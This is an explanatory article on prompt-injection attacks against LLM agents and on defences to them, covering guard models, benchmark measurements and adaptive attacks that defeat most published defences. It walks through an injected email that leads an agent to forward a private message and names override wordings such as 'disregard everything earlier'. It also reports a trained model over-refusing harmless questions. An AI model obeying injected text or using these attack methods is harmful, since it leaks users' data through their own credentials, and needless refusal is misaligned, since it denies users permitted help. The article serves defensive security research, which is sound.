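# Deterministic and probabilistic defences against prompt injection in LLM agents: what attack success rates show

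## What is prompt injection, and what separates a deterministic from a probabilistic defence?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text and follow instructions written in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, those of its developer and user. The name dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application to get round its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves them in a web page, an email or a shared document that somebody else's model reads in the course of its work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. From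 here on, "injection" on its own means the indirect kind.

Prompt injection became more dangerous once models could act. An LLM agent is a language model that completes a user's task by repeatedly calling tools (email, files, payments) and reading their results. It acts with the user's permissions while reading text written by strangers. A successful injection can therefore set off a chain of real actions as well as produce a bad answer, as the security researcher Ariel Fogel warned at a trade conference in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

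### The agent loop, and one email too many

In an LLM agent, an application made of ordinary code sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a plain answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They add that the model only requests a tool call and the application decides whether to execute it, a detail on which every deterministic defence depends.

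For example, an office assistant might be able to read and send its user's email. The user asks it to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager (Costa and colleagues open with the same request). One of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a private message from the mailbox to an address outside the company.

1. The application sends the model the system prompt and the request. Everything in the context so far comes from the developer or the user.
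2. The model outputs a call to the tool that reads email, and the application runs it.
3. The application appends the emails to the history, the stranger's included.
4. The model processes the request and the emails together and produces its next output. If all goes well, this is a call that sends a summary to the manager. If the injection works, it is a call that sends the private message to the outsider.
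5. Without a defence, the application runs either call with the user's credentials.

The stranger needed only the user's email address and did not have to break into any system. The mail server receives a normal message from a legitimate account. The stranger's text also stays in the history, so a model that ignores it at step 4 will process it again at every later turn of the task.

### Why the injected instruction works

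The application records the source of each piece of text by keeping the history as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. But before each query it joins the list into a single string, which the model receives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written application passes it to the database as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the structure of the query beforehand, and the database engine then treats the user's input only as data, never as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix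 for prompt injection. An LLM only predicts the next token, and a prompt has no boundary between commands and data for a parser to enforce.

Developers instead use role tags, special markers around each message that show its source. They train the model to give the tags different authority and to treat a tool result as information, never as an order. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in five different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed the tags. Under the correct tags, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning".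 With every tag removed, they scored 83%. With the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, they again scored 85% as "reasoning" and only 2% as "user".

An injection exploits the same weakness when text in a tool result imitates a user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This strong correlation doesn't prove causation, but it fits the explanation that the tags are one of several cues to a text's role and that the attacker controls the others.

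Later work has not overturned the diagnosis. The September survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats injection as an architectural problem that a better system prompt will not remove. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found it attractive to carry instructions on a separate channel, much as telephone networks moved their control tones off the voice line, but saw no straightforward way to do this with current models.

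### Two definitions

Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025) defines both terms. A probabilistic defence makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it may fail to stop or notice some of them. A deterministic defence uses a design choice to guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed, even if the system contains probabilistic components such as an LLM. This guarantee covers a stated class of harmful actions, not safety in general.

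Microsoft also sorts defences by their aim. Prevention hardens the application so that the model is less likely to follow injected instructions. Detection tries to spot those instructions before they influence the output. Impact limitation keeps a hijacked model from doing damage, on the assumption that some injections will get through. In principle, both deterministic and probabilistic defences can serve any of these aims. However, Microsoft calls deterministic detection an open research challenge, and the deterministic measures it describes in its own products mostly limit impact. One blocks a known attack in which the model outputs an image link with stolen data in the web address, so that the user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it loads the image.

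The emphasis is on impact because the application cannot control how the model interprets the stranger's email, but it can control what happens to the tool call at step 5 of the loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states that an injection may still cause unsafe suggestions, but it cannot produce forbidden actions through the tools that a non-LLM monitor covers. So even if the injection fully hijacks the model, the private message stays in the mailbox. For defences that label data by its origin, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this guarantee conditional on appropriate labels and correctly specified policies, which are the rules that code consults to allow or refuse a tool call. For example, if a policy permits email to any address, an injection can still get the private message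 sent to the attacker.

Probabilistic defences can still be useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) states that defences inside the model's own text channel offer no guarantee, which does not mean that they always fail. Some of them hold known attacks to low success rates.

### Repeatable is not the same as guaranteed

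Microsoft's definition attributes the shortfall of probabilistic defences to "randomness in the system" and gives the decoding step of an LLM as its example. At that step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one. Removing this randomness does not make a defence deterministic.

Suppose a company screens incoming email with a classifier that uses no randomness, so the same email always gets the same verdict. This classifier is deterministic in the computer science sense. Suppose it also catches all 1,000 injections in a test set. That result doesn't guarantee that it will catch the next one, which an attacker can word however they like. If one wording gets past the classifier, repeatability helps the attacker, because the same wording will get past it every time.

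By contrast, a rule in the application's code can make the email tool refuse any recipient outside the company. The rule checks only the recipient in the tool call, not the stranger's text, so it gives the same protection for any email and any model output, however random the model is. The two kinds of defence therefore differ in the range of inputs over which their claims hold. The rule's claim holds for all inputs, while the classifier's holds for the inputs somebody tested and may hold for similar ones.

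Two pieces of evidence support this reading of the definitions. Hines and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, and found no notable effect on how often injections succeeded. Costa and colleagues assume for simplicity that the model is a deterministic function when they prove a security property of their own deterministic defence. Their protection still comes from a policy check before each tool call, and an undefended agent built on the same deterministic model would have no protection.

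A list of banned phrases is a borderline case, but it is a probabilistic defence against the theft. The list is plain code that sits outside the model and always behaves the same way, and it guarantees that those exact phrases will not reach the model. However, no harmful action depends on an exact phrase, and David C advises wariness of such lists because an attacker can rephrase in infinitely many ways.

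### Warning prompts and Spotlighting

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt not to obey instructions it finds in documents. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the warning made almost no difference. They then tried three ways of changing the untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, which they called Spotlighting.

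- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing in between. It roughly halved the attack success rate (the share of attacked cases in which the injection works) on GPT-3.5-Turbo.
- Datamarking threads a special character through the whole document, for instance in place of every space. In summarisation, success fell from about 50% to about 3% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 40% to zero on the older text-davinci-003.
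- Encoding converts the document into a scheme such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode as it reads. On GPT-3.5-Turbo success fell to zero in summarisation and 1.8% in question answering.

Some of the protection measured for encoding may have come from GPT-3.5-Turbo's inability to read the encoded document properly. The model decoded text so badly that its performance on ordinary language tasks dropped sharply, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

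Hines and colleagues also considered how an attacker would respond. Anyone who learns the delimiter can write it into their own text and appear to close the document early. An attack written without spaces evades datamarking that relies on spaces. A reversible letter-substitution cipher is worse than no defence, since the attacker can write text that the cipher turns into a plain instruction. To make the marker hard to forge, they propose a new random one for each query. If it has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. This mathematical bound covers only forging the marker, so the model can still follow an instruction inside a correctly marked document.

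Researchers have not settled why Spotlighting helps. Hines and colleagues suppose that it makes the boundary between sources more obvious to the model, but say they lack a clear understanding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests by Google's engineers of a version that inserts a control token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and adds a warning to the system prompt. The results suggested that the insertions work by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which makes the model less likely to process it as an instruction. If so, the defence depends on how the attack splits into tokens, and the engineers expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence have since succeeded far more often than the 2024 figures would suggest. Narisetty and colleagues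 cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both Spotlighting and "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

### The main families

| Family | What happens to the stranger's email | Main aim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompts, including Spotlighting | The application marks it as data and tells the model to obey nothing in it | Prevention | Probabilistic |
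| Guard models | A separate model screens it for injections | Detection | Probabilistic |
| Trained models | The agent's own model has had training to ignore instructions in it | Prevention | Probabilistic |
| Information-flow rules | Code labels it untrusted and refuses risky tool calls that depend on it | Limiting impact | Deterministic, if the labels and policies are right |
| Rules on plans and tool calls | Code fixes the agent's steps before the model reads it, or restricts whom the agent may write to | Limiting impact | Deterministic, if the rules are right |

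Where a defence acts does not determine whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 defence papers by where the defence intervenes: 18 work on the text going in and out of the model, 7 on the model's weights or internal states, and 16 on the agent's actions. Several in the last group ask another LLM whether a proposed tool call serves the user's request. These checks run at the right point, just before execution, but they are probabilistic because an attacker may also be able to mislead the LLM that makes the decision.

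Other systems mix the two kinds more closely. RTBAS, a research system from 2025, allows or blocks tool calls based on labels on the data, but an LLM judge helps decide which labels apply. Progent checks every tool call against fixed rules in code, and an LLM can write those rules. Costa and colleagues, who built the information-flow system FIDES, mention that an operator might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they caution against weakening the guarantee this way. In the Project X case, if the stranger fooled the classifier, the code would still enforce its rule without exception, but it would be relying on a wrong label.

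## What does an attack success rate measure?

The percentages that Hines and colleagues reported for Spotlighting are attack success rates (ASRs), the usual measure of a defence against injection. To measure an ASR, researchers run an agent on a set of attacked cases. Each case pairs a user task, such as summarising the emails about Project X, with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as forwarding a private message to an outsider. The researchers plant an injection in something the agent will read, then check which of the two tasks it carried out. They also run the user tasks with no injection present. This gives three fractions:

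- ASR = attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked cases
- Clean utility = user tasks the agent completes with no injection present ÷ all user tasks
- Utility under attack = attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all attacked cases

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero, so the ASR means little without the utility figures. *CT0* (2026) tested 32 user tasks with two injections for each, making 64 attacked cases. Adding a guard model to screen tool results and proposed actions cut the ASR from 16 of 64 (25%) to 4 of 64 (6%), but it also cut clean utility from 23 of 32 tasks (72%) to 13 of 32 (41%). In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), an injection detector brought the ASR on the τ-bench benchmark down to 0%, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its tasks with no attack present, compared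 with 51.7% without the detector.

The ASR and utility under attack need not add up to 100% because, as *SecOPD* (2026) notes, an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. It might send the manager the summary and also send the private message to the outsider. The user would then get the result they asked for and might not notice the theft.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many published ASRs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment with 74 tools and dummy emails, calendars, bank accounts and web pages. Its tasks fall into four suites, and every user task is paired with every injection task in the same suite. This gave 629 attacked cases in the original release. Version 1.2.1 has 949, and all the additional cases are in the Workspace suite.

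| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Attacked cases, 2024 | Attacked cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The overall ASR depends on how many cases come from each suite. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for an undefended agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attack succeeded in 25 of 105 Slack cases, 12 of 144 in Banking, 8 of 140 in Travel and none of 560 in Workspace. The overall ASR was 4.7% (45 of 949 cases). If only the 240 original Workspace cases had been included, again with no successes, it would have been 7.2%.

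AgentDojo uses ordinary code to decide whether a task succeeded. Each user task has a function that compares the environment before and after the run and can also read the agent's final answer. Each injection task has a similar function that checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

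LLM judges also make ordinary mistakes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge whether attacks had succeeded, based on the agent's first response, and compared its verdicts with those of AgentDojo's code. GPT-5-mini missed no successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it judged successful against the small open model Qwen3-4B had achieved their goal.

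### How checks miscount

A simpler check searches the agent's output for a piece of the attacker's text, but this can count a harmless quotation as a successful attack. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a unique token in each injection and count a success if the token appears in the arguments of any outbound tool call. In one of their tests, the agent's task is to email a summary of some notes to a supervisor. If the agent quoted the injected instruction in that email, including the token, to warn the supervisor, the attack would count as a success even though the attacker had received nothing.

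AgentDojo's checks on the environment avoid this problem but can miss attacks that partly succeed. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that if the attacker wants copies of all unread emails, the attack counts only if exactly those emails arrive. An agent that leaks half of them, or mistypes the attacker's address, scores the same as one that ignored the injection. One of the original Travel attacks asked the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It had an ASR of 0% on GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore compares AgentDojo's strict check with a relaxed one, to distinguish acting on the attacker's instruction from carrying it out exactly.

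Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the utility figures. In some AgentDojo cases, the injection overwrites information the user's task requires, such as the amounts on a bill the agent has to pay, so even an agent that ignores the injection fails. In another case, an agent that sends the right message plus an extra one fails because the check requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox. Fixing such cases raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

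Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a larger error in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to those available at each step, even if the agent had not selected them, and counted any call to one as a success. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

### The model and the wording behind a low figure

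A low ASR with a defence in place is evidence for the defence only if the ASR is higher without it. In the Workspace results from *What Can Be Enforced?*, the undefended agent's ASR was already 0 of 560, so any defence would have scored the same. Newer models raise the same problem because their undefended ASR can already be low. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro agent.

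An attack on an undefended model may fail because the model's training makes it resist, or because the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the malicious task even after an injection had hijacked them. This pattern doesn't always hold, as Hofer and colleagues found GPT-5 far more resistant than Qwen3-4B.

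The wording of the test attack can affect the success rate more than the defence does. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested three of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks on the same undefended agent, built on gpt-oss-120b. A bare instruction succeeded in 2.2% of cases, an instruction to disregard everything earlier in 3.1%, and the same goals presented as an important message in 26.5%.

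Yu and colleagues also report an average ASR of 7.9% for this agent, but that average counts the runs with no attack as zero. Even without those runs, an average would be less relevant than the 26.5% for the best wording, because an attacker can choose that wording. Picking the best wording separately for each case is even more effective. Debenedetti and colleagues gained another 10% this way with only four wordings.

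### Static, adaptive, white-box and black-box tests

All of these wordings are static attacks, fixed texts that somebody wrote before knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker revises the text in response to how the defended agent behaves. A white-box adaptive attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box one sees only its outputs or effects. Hofer and colleagues also distinguish attackers who know the user's exact task from those who need a text that works for many tasks. A stranger who sends an email is usually in the second group.

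Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, compared static attacks with a black-box method that revises its text after each failure:

1. The method wraps the attacker's goal in a disguise and runs the agent on the result.
2. Fixed rules label the outcome as a success, a partial success, a detection or no effect, and describe what happened.
3. If the attack failed, a second LLM rewrites the text, using the history of earlier attempts.
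4. The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

On 510 AgentDojo cases, revising the benchmark's static attack text raised the attack success rate (ASR) on an undefended agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% to 47.8%. The ASR rose by about 6 to 10 percentage points on three other models. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent pre-written tool results, the static attacks succeeded in 0% to 4% of cases and the revised ones in 33% to 90%, so the low static rates were not evidence that the models could resist injections.

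Some of this increase may come from the number of attempts rather than from better text, because the loop stops only when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The method also uses the agent's tool calls. A stranger sending an email would not normally see these, but could practise on their own copy of the agent. In 28.8% of the DeepSeek cases, the attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's task, which amounts to about three in five successful attacks.

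The advantage was smaller with AgentDojo's optional defences switched on. With sandwiching, the ASR was 14.9% for the revised texts and 12.7% for the static text. When the agent had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted text, the ASR was 0.4% for both.

Hofer and colleagues tested how reliable automated attacks are on 80 AgentDojo cases, using agents with no added defence. They adapted two methods from research on jailbreaking, in which users try to get round a model's safety training. GCG, a white-box method, uses the model's weights to estimate which token substitutions would make the desired output more likely. TAP, a black-box method, uses one LLM to write many variants of an attack and another to score the agent's responses, then continues the search from the best variants. On Qwen3-4B, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2% and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had more access to the model.

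Access to the weights seems to have helped GCG little, since random substitutions did about as well in a separate test. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, also found gradient-based methods like GCG the least effective. A white-box attack may therefore fail because its search is poor rather than because the agent is robust.

TAP is limited by the LLM that writes the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote texts meant to work across tasks, the ASR on Qwen3-4B was 45.2%, compared with 10.7% when GPT-5-mini wrote them. Safety training can also make the attacking LLM refuse to write attacks, so a low ASR may partly reflect the limits of the attacker's tools.

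Attackers may also develop a text on an open model and use it against a closed one. In one test, texts from 20 cases where GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% of runs on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low success rate for transferred texts does not show that a model is safe from an attacker who can query it directly.

### Many tries at a low rate

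Against GPT-5, a frontier model when Hofer and colleagues ran their tests, TAP's ASR was only 4.7%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 1% and independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and researchers already allow automated attackers this many tries. *Learning to Inject* (2026), for example, allows 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker's goal.

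Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. An average of 1% could mean that every case has a 1% chance of success, or that one case in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second situation, the formula overstates the risk because sending the same text again gains the attacker nothing. It understates the risk when an attacker learns from each failure and improves their chances.

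For GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues made four separate attempts to find a working text for each case and ran each text six times. The ASR was 4.5% for texts tailored to a single case and 4.7% for texts meant for any task. However, the tailored texts succeeded at least once in about 14% of cases, and the general ones in 30%. The formula gives about 17% for both kinds if each attempt counts as one try, and about two thirds if every run counts. The ASR for single tries therefore can't replace a direct measurement of how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

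### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a defence stops all *n* attacks in a test. The true success rate *p* may still be above zero, since even a weak defence can be lucky in a small test. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

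For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero successes in 40 cases are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. Wang and Zhang got this result for two Claude models in one test and, using a slightly different method, report an interval of 0% to 8%. Zero successes in all 949 AgentDojo cases lowers the bound to about 0.3%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases without a success. If the true rate were at the bound, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another *n* independent tries.

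AgentDojo's 949 cases are also not independent. They recombine 97 user tasks with a few dozen attacker goals, and a typical test uses the same wording around every goal. The effective number of cases is therefore smaller than 949, and the true upper bound on the attack success rate is higher than 0.3%.

An upper bound on the attack success rate holds only for attacks like those in the test. Wang and Zhang placed 24 injections in the stored memory of an agent built on DeepSeek, and none succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 12%. They then placed eight in the results of the agent's tools, and all eight succeeded.

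A change of wording can have a similar effect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a defence in which an LLM rewrites each tool result to remove injected instructions. Against a static attack on AgentDojo, the ASR was 0%. They then attacked the Slack suite with deceptive templates, followed by an adaptive attacker that knew about the defence, and the combined ASR reached 30%. Zero successes in the 105 static Slack cases give an upper bound of about 3% on the ASR. That bound may well be right for the static attack, but it does not cover texts written to get past the defence.

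## How do guard models work, and which attacks still get past them?

Guard models screen untrusted text before the agent's own model reads it. In the Project X example, a guard model would check the stranger's email as soon as the email tool returns it. Most guard models are classifiers that label text as either harmless or an injection.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

Developers build and run such a classifier in four steps:

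1. They collect examples of harmless text and of injections, and label each one. For the open classifier now known as PIGuard, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, assembled 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers exploit, such as CSV files, were rare in those datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini write extra injections in 17 formats.
2. They fine-tune a small language model on the examples, adjusting its weights so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. PIGuard starts from DeBERTa, a small model for analysing text rather than writing it.
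3. The trained classifier gives each new text a score for how likely it is to contain an injection. Code flags the text if the score is above a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. The application acts on the flag. It can withhold the text, stop the task or cut out the suspicious part. *SpanGuard* (2026) describes a tool called PromptLocate that pinpoints the injected instructions within a text.

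Lowering a guard model's threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. If some harmless texts score higher than some injections, any threshold will miss some injections or flag some harmless text.

### Four classifiers

Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small classifiers of this type, trained on different data. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders can test it but not inspect it. Li and Liu compared the three open classifiers with GPT-4o, a large general model that they asked to spot injections.

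| Guard | Injections caught | Ordinary harmless text passed | Harmless text with trigger words passed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every injection, but only because it flagged nearly every input. Protect AI's detector was far more usable but missed about half the injections. PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o in about one five-hundredth of the time, although its developers ran this comparison.

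The trigger words in the table, such as "ignore", are much more common in injections than in ordinary text. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing them and found that the older classifiers often flagged a sentence for the word alone. To correct this in PIGuard, they fed an early version of the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every token it flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. It correctly passed 87% of the trigger-word sentences, up from 64%, and caught slightly more injections than before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the classifier under its present name in *PIGuard*.

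### Learning the wording instead of the intent

Trigger words still affect other guards. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each. Protect AI's detector flagged 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless text. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer version, flagged 11.5% and 7.4%, respectively.

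Those two sets contain different texts, so something other than the trigger words might explain the gap. To check, the researchers removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran the guards again. Protect AI's false alarm rate fell to 23.8% and Prompt Guard 2's to 1.7%, which is good evidence that the words caused most of their false alarms. This explanation doesn't fit Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier that flagged 58.5% of the prompts with the words and still flagged 47.7% without them.

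Li, Yu and colleagues found another shortcut in agent models trained to resist injections. In most of the training examples, the injection comes near the end of the prompt. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time before this training and 90% of the time after it.

The study measures false alarms, not missed attacks. But a classifier that relies on typical attack wording probably also misses injections that avoid this wording, and the tests with adaptive attackers described below support this.

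### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose that 1% of the texts an agent reads contain an injection, and that the guard catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. Out of 10,000 texts:

- 100 contain an injection. The guard flags 95 of them and misses 5.
- 9,900 are harmless. The guard flags 198 of them.

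The guard raises 293 alarms, of which 95 are real. As a formula, the share of real alarms is

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

If only one text in 1,000 contains an injection, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 5%. Cutting false alarms raises this share much more than catching the last few injections. If 1% of texts contained an injection and the false alarm rate were 0.1%, about 91% of alarms would be real.

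False alarms also accumulate within a task, because an agent may read many texts to complete one request. With a 2% false alarm rate and 20 harmless texts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%, if the errors are independent. If the application stops the task at every alarm, about a third of such tasks will fail even when there is no attack. This gives developers a reason to raise the threshold, which lets more injections through.

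### Rewriting the text: DataFilter

A false alarm does less damage if the guard removes only part of the text. DataFilter, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, is a small language model that reads the untrusted text and writes a cleaned copy. The agent's model receives only the copy.

DataFilter takes both the user's request and the text to be filtered as input. Its developers trained it to remove only instructions that are malicious or unrelated to the request, because deleting every instruction could also remove content the user needs. For example, one of AgentDojo's emails is a to-do list for the week, which the user may well ask about. The training data consisted of texts with and without simulated injections, each paired with the correct output.

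In its developers' tests on three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average ASR from over 40% to 2.2%, while utility fell by about 1%. For each benchmark, they counted the most successful of several ready-made attacks, which is stricter than averaging them. But they didn't test attacks that automatically search for text that works, and they acknowledge that DataFilter may be vulnerable to the most sophisticated attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a similar rewriting defence, which did much worse once they adapted the attack to it. AutoDojo has since tested DataFilter, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector against adaptive attacks.

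### Testing what the text does: DataSentinel and MELON

Another approach is to let a model read the text and see whether it gets distracted. DataSentinel, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), works as follows:

1. The detector generates a random secret key.
2. It tells a separate LLM to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text.
3. If the LLM repeats the key, the text passes. If it does not, the detector concludes that an instruction in the text has diverted the LLM, and flags the text.

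This method exploits the weakness that causes prompt injection. An LLM that easily follows injected instructions makes a good detector, even though it would be a bad agent, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to be *more* vulnerable. The fine-tuning alternates between two steps. The first optimises injections to hijack the application's model while the detecting LLM still repeats the key. The second trains the detecting LLM to stop repeating the key when it reads those injections, but to keep repeating it for clean text. This is a minimax problem, in which the detector minimises its errors against an attacker who tries to maximise them.

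In the developers' tests, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections. The same key test with an ordinary LLM had a false alarm rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector except the key. They also found DataSentinel less effective when the attacker wants the model to do the user's own task but get it wrong. For instance, a spammer could try to make a spam filter misclassify a message by using misleading content instead of a new instruction.

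MELON, another research defence, runs the agent's model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags it as an injection. In the Project X example, a hijacked model would try to forward the private message in both runs.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

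The broadest test of these defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tests attacks on twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

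In all four attack methods used, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results, keeps the best texts and revises them.

- **Gradient-based attacks** such as GCG were unreliable, and the researchers used them only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an LLM to write attacks. The LLM gets five attempts per session, sees the defended system's responses and a score, and the training then updates its weights to favour what worked.
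- **Search** keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new variants of earlier candidates, and another LLM rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries to the defended agent.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

| Defence | Kind | Result of the automated attacks |
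|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Warning prompt | ASR above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Warning prompt | ASR of 95% or more |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Warning prompt | ASR of 98% |
| StruQ | Trained model | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | ASR of 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trained model | ASR of 100% |
| Protect AI | Guard model | ASR of 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Guard model | ASR of 94% |
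| Model Armor | Guard model | ASR of 90% |
| PIGuard | Guard model | ASR of 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | ASR of 95% |

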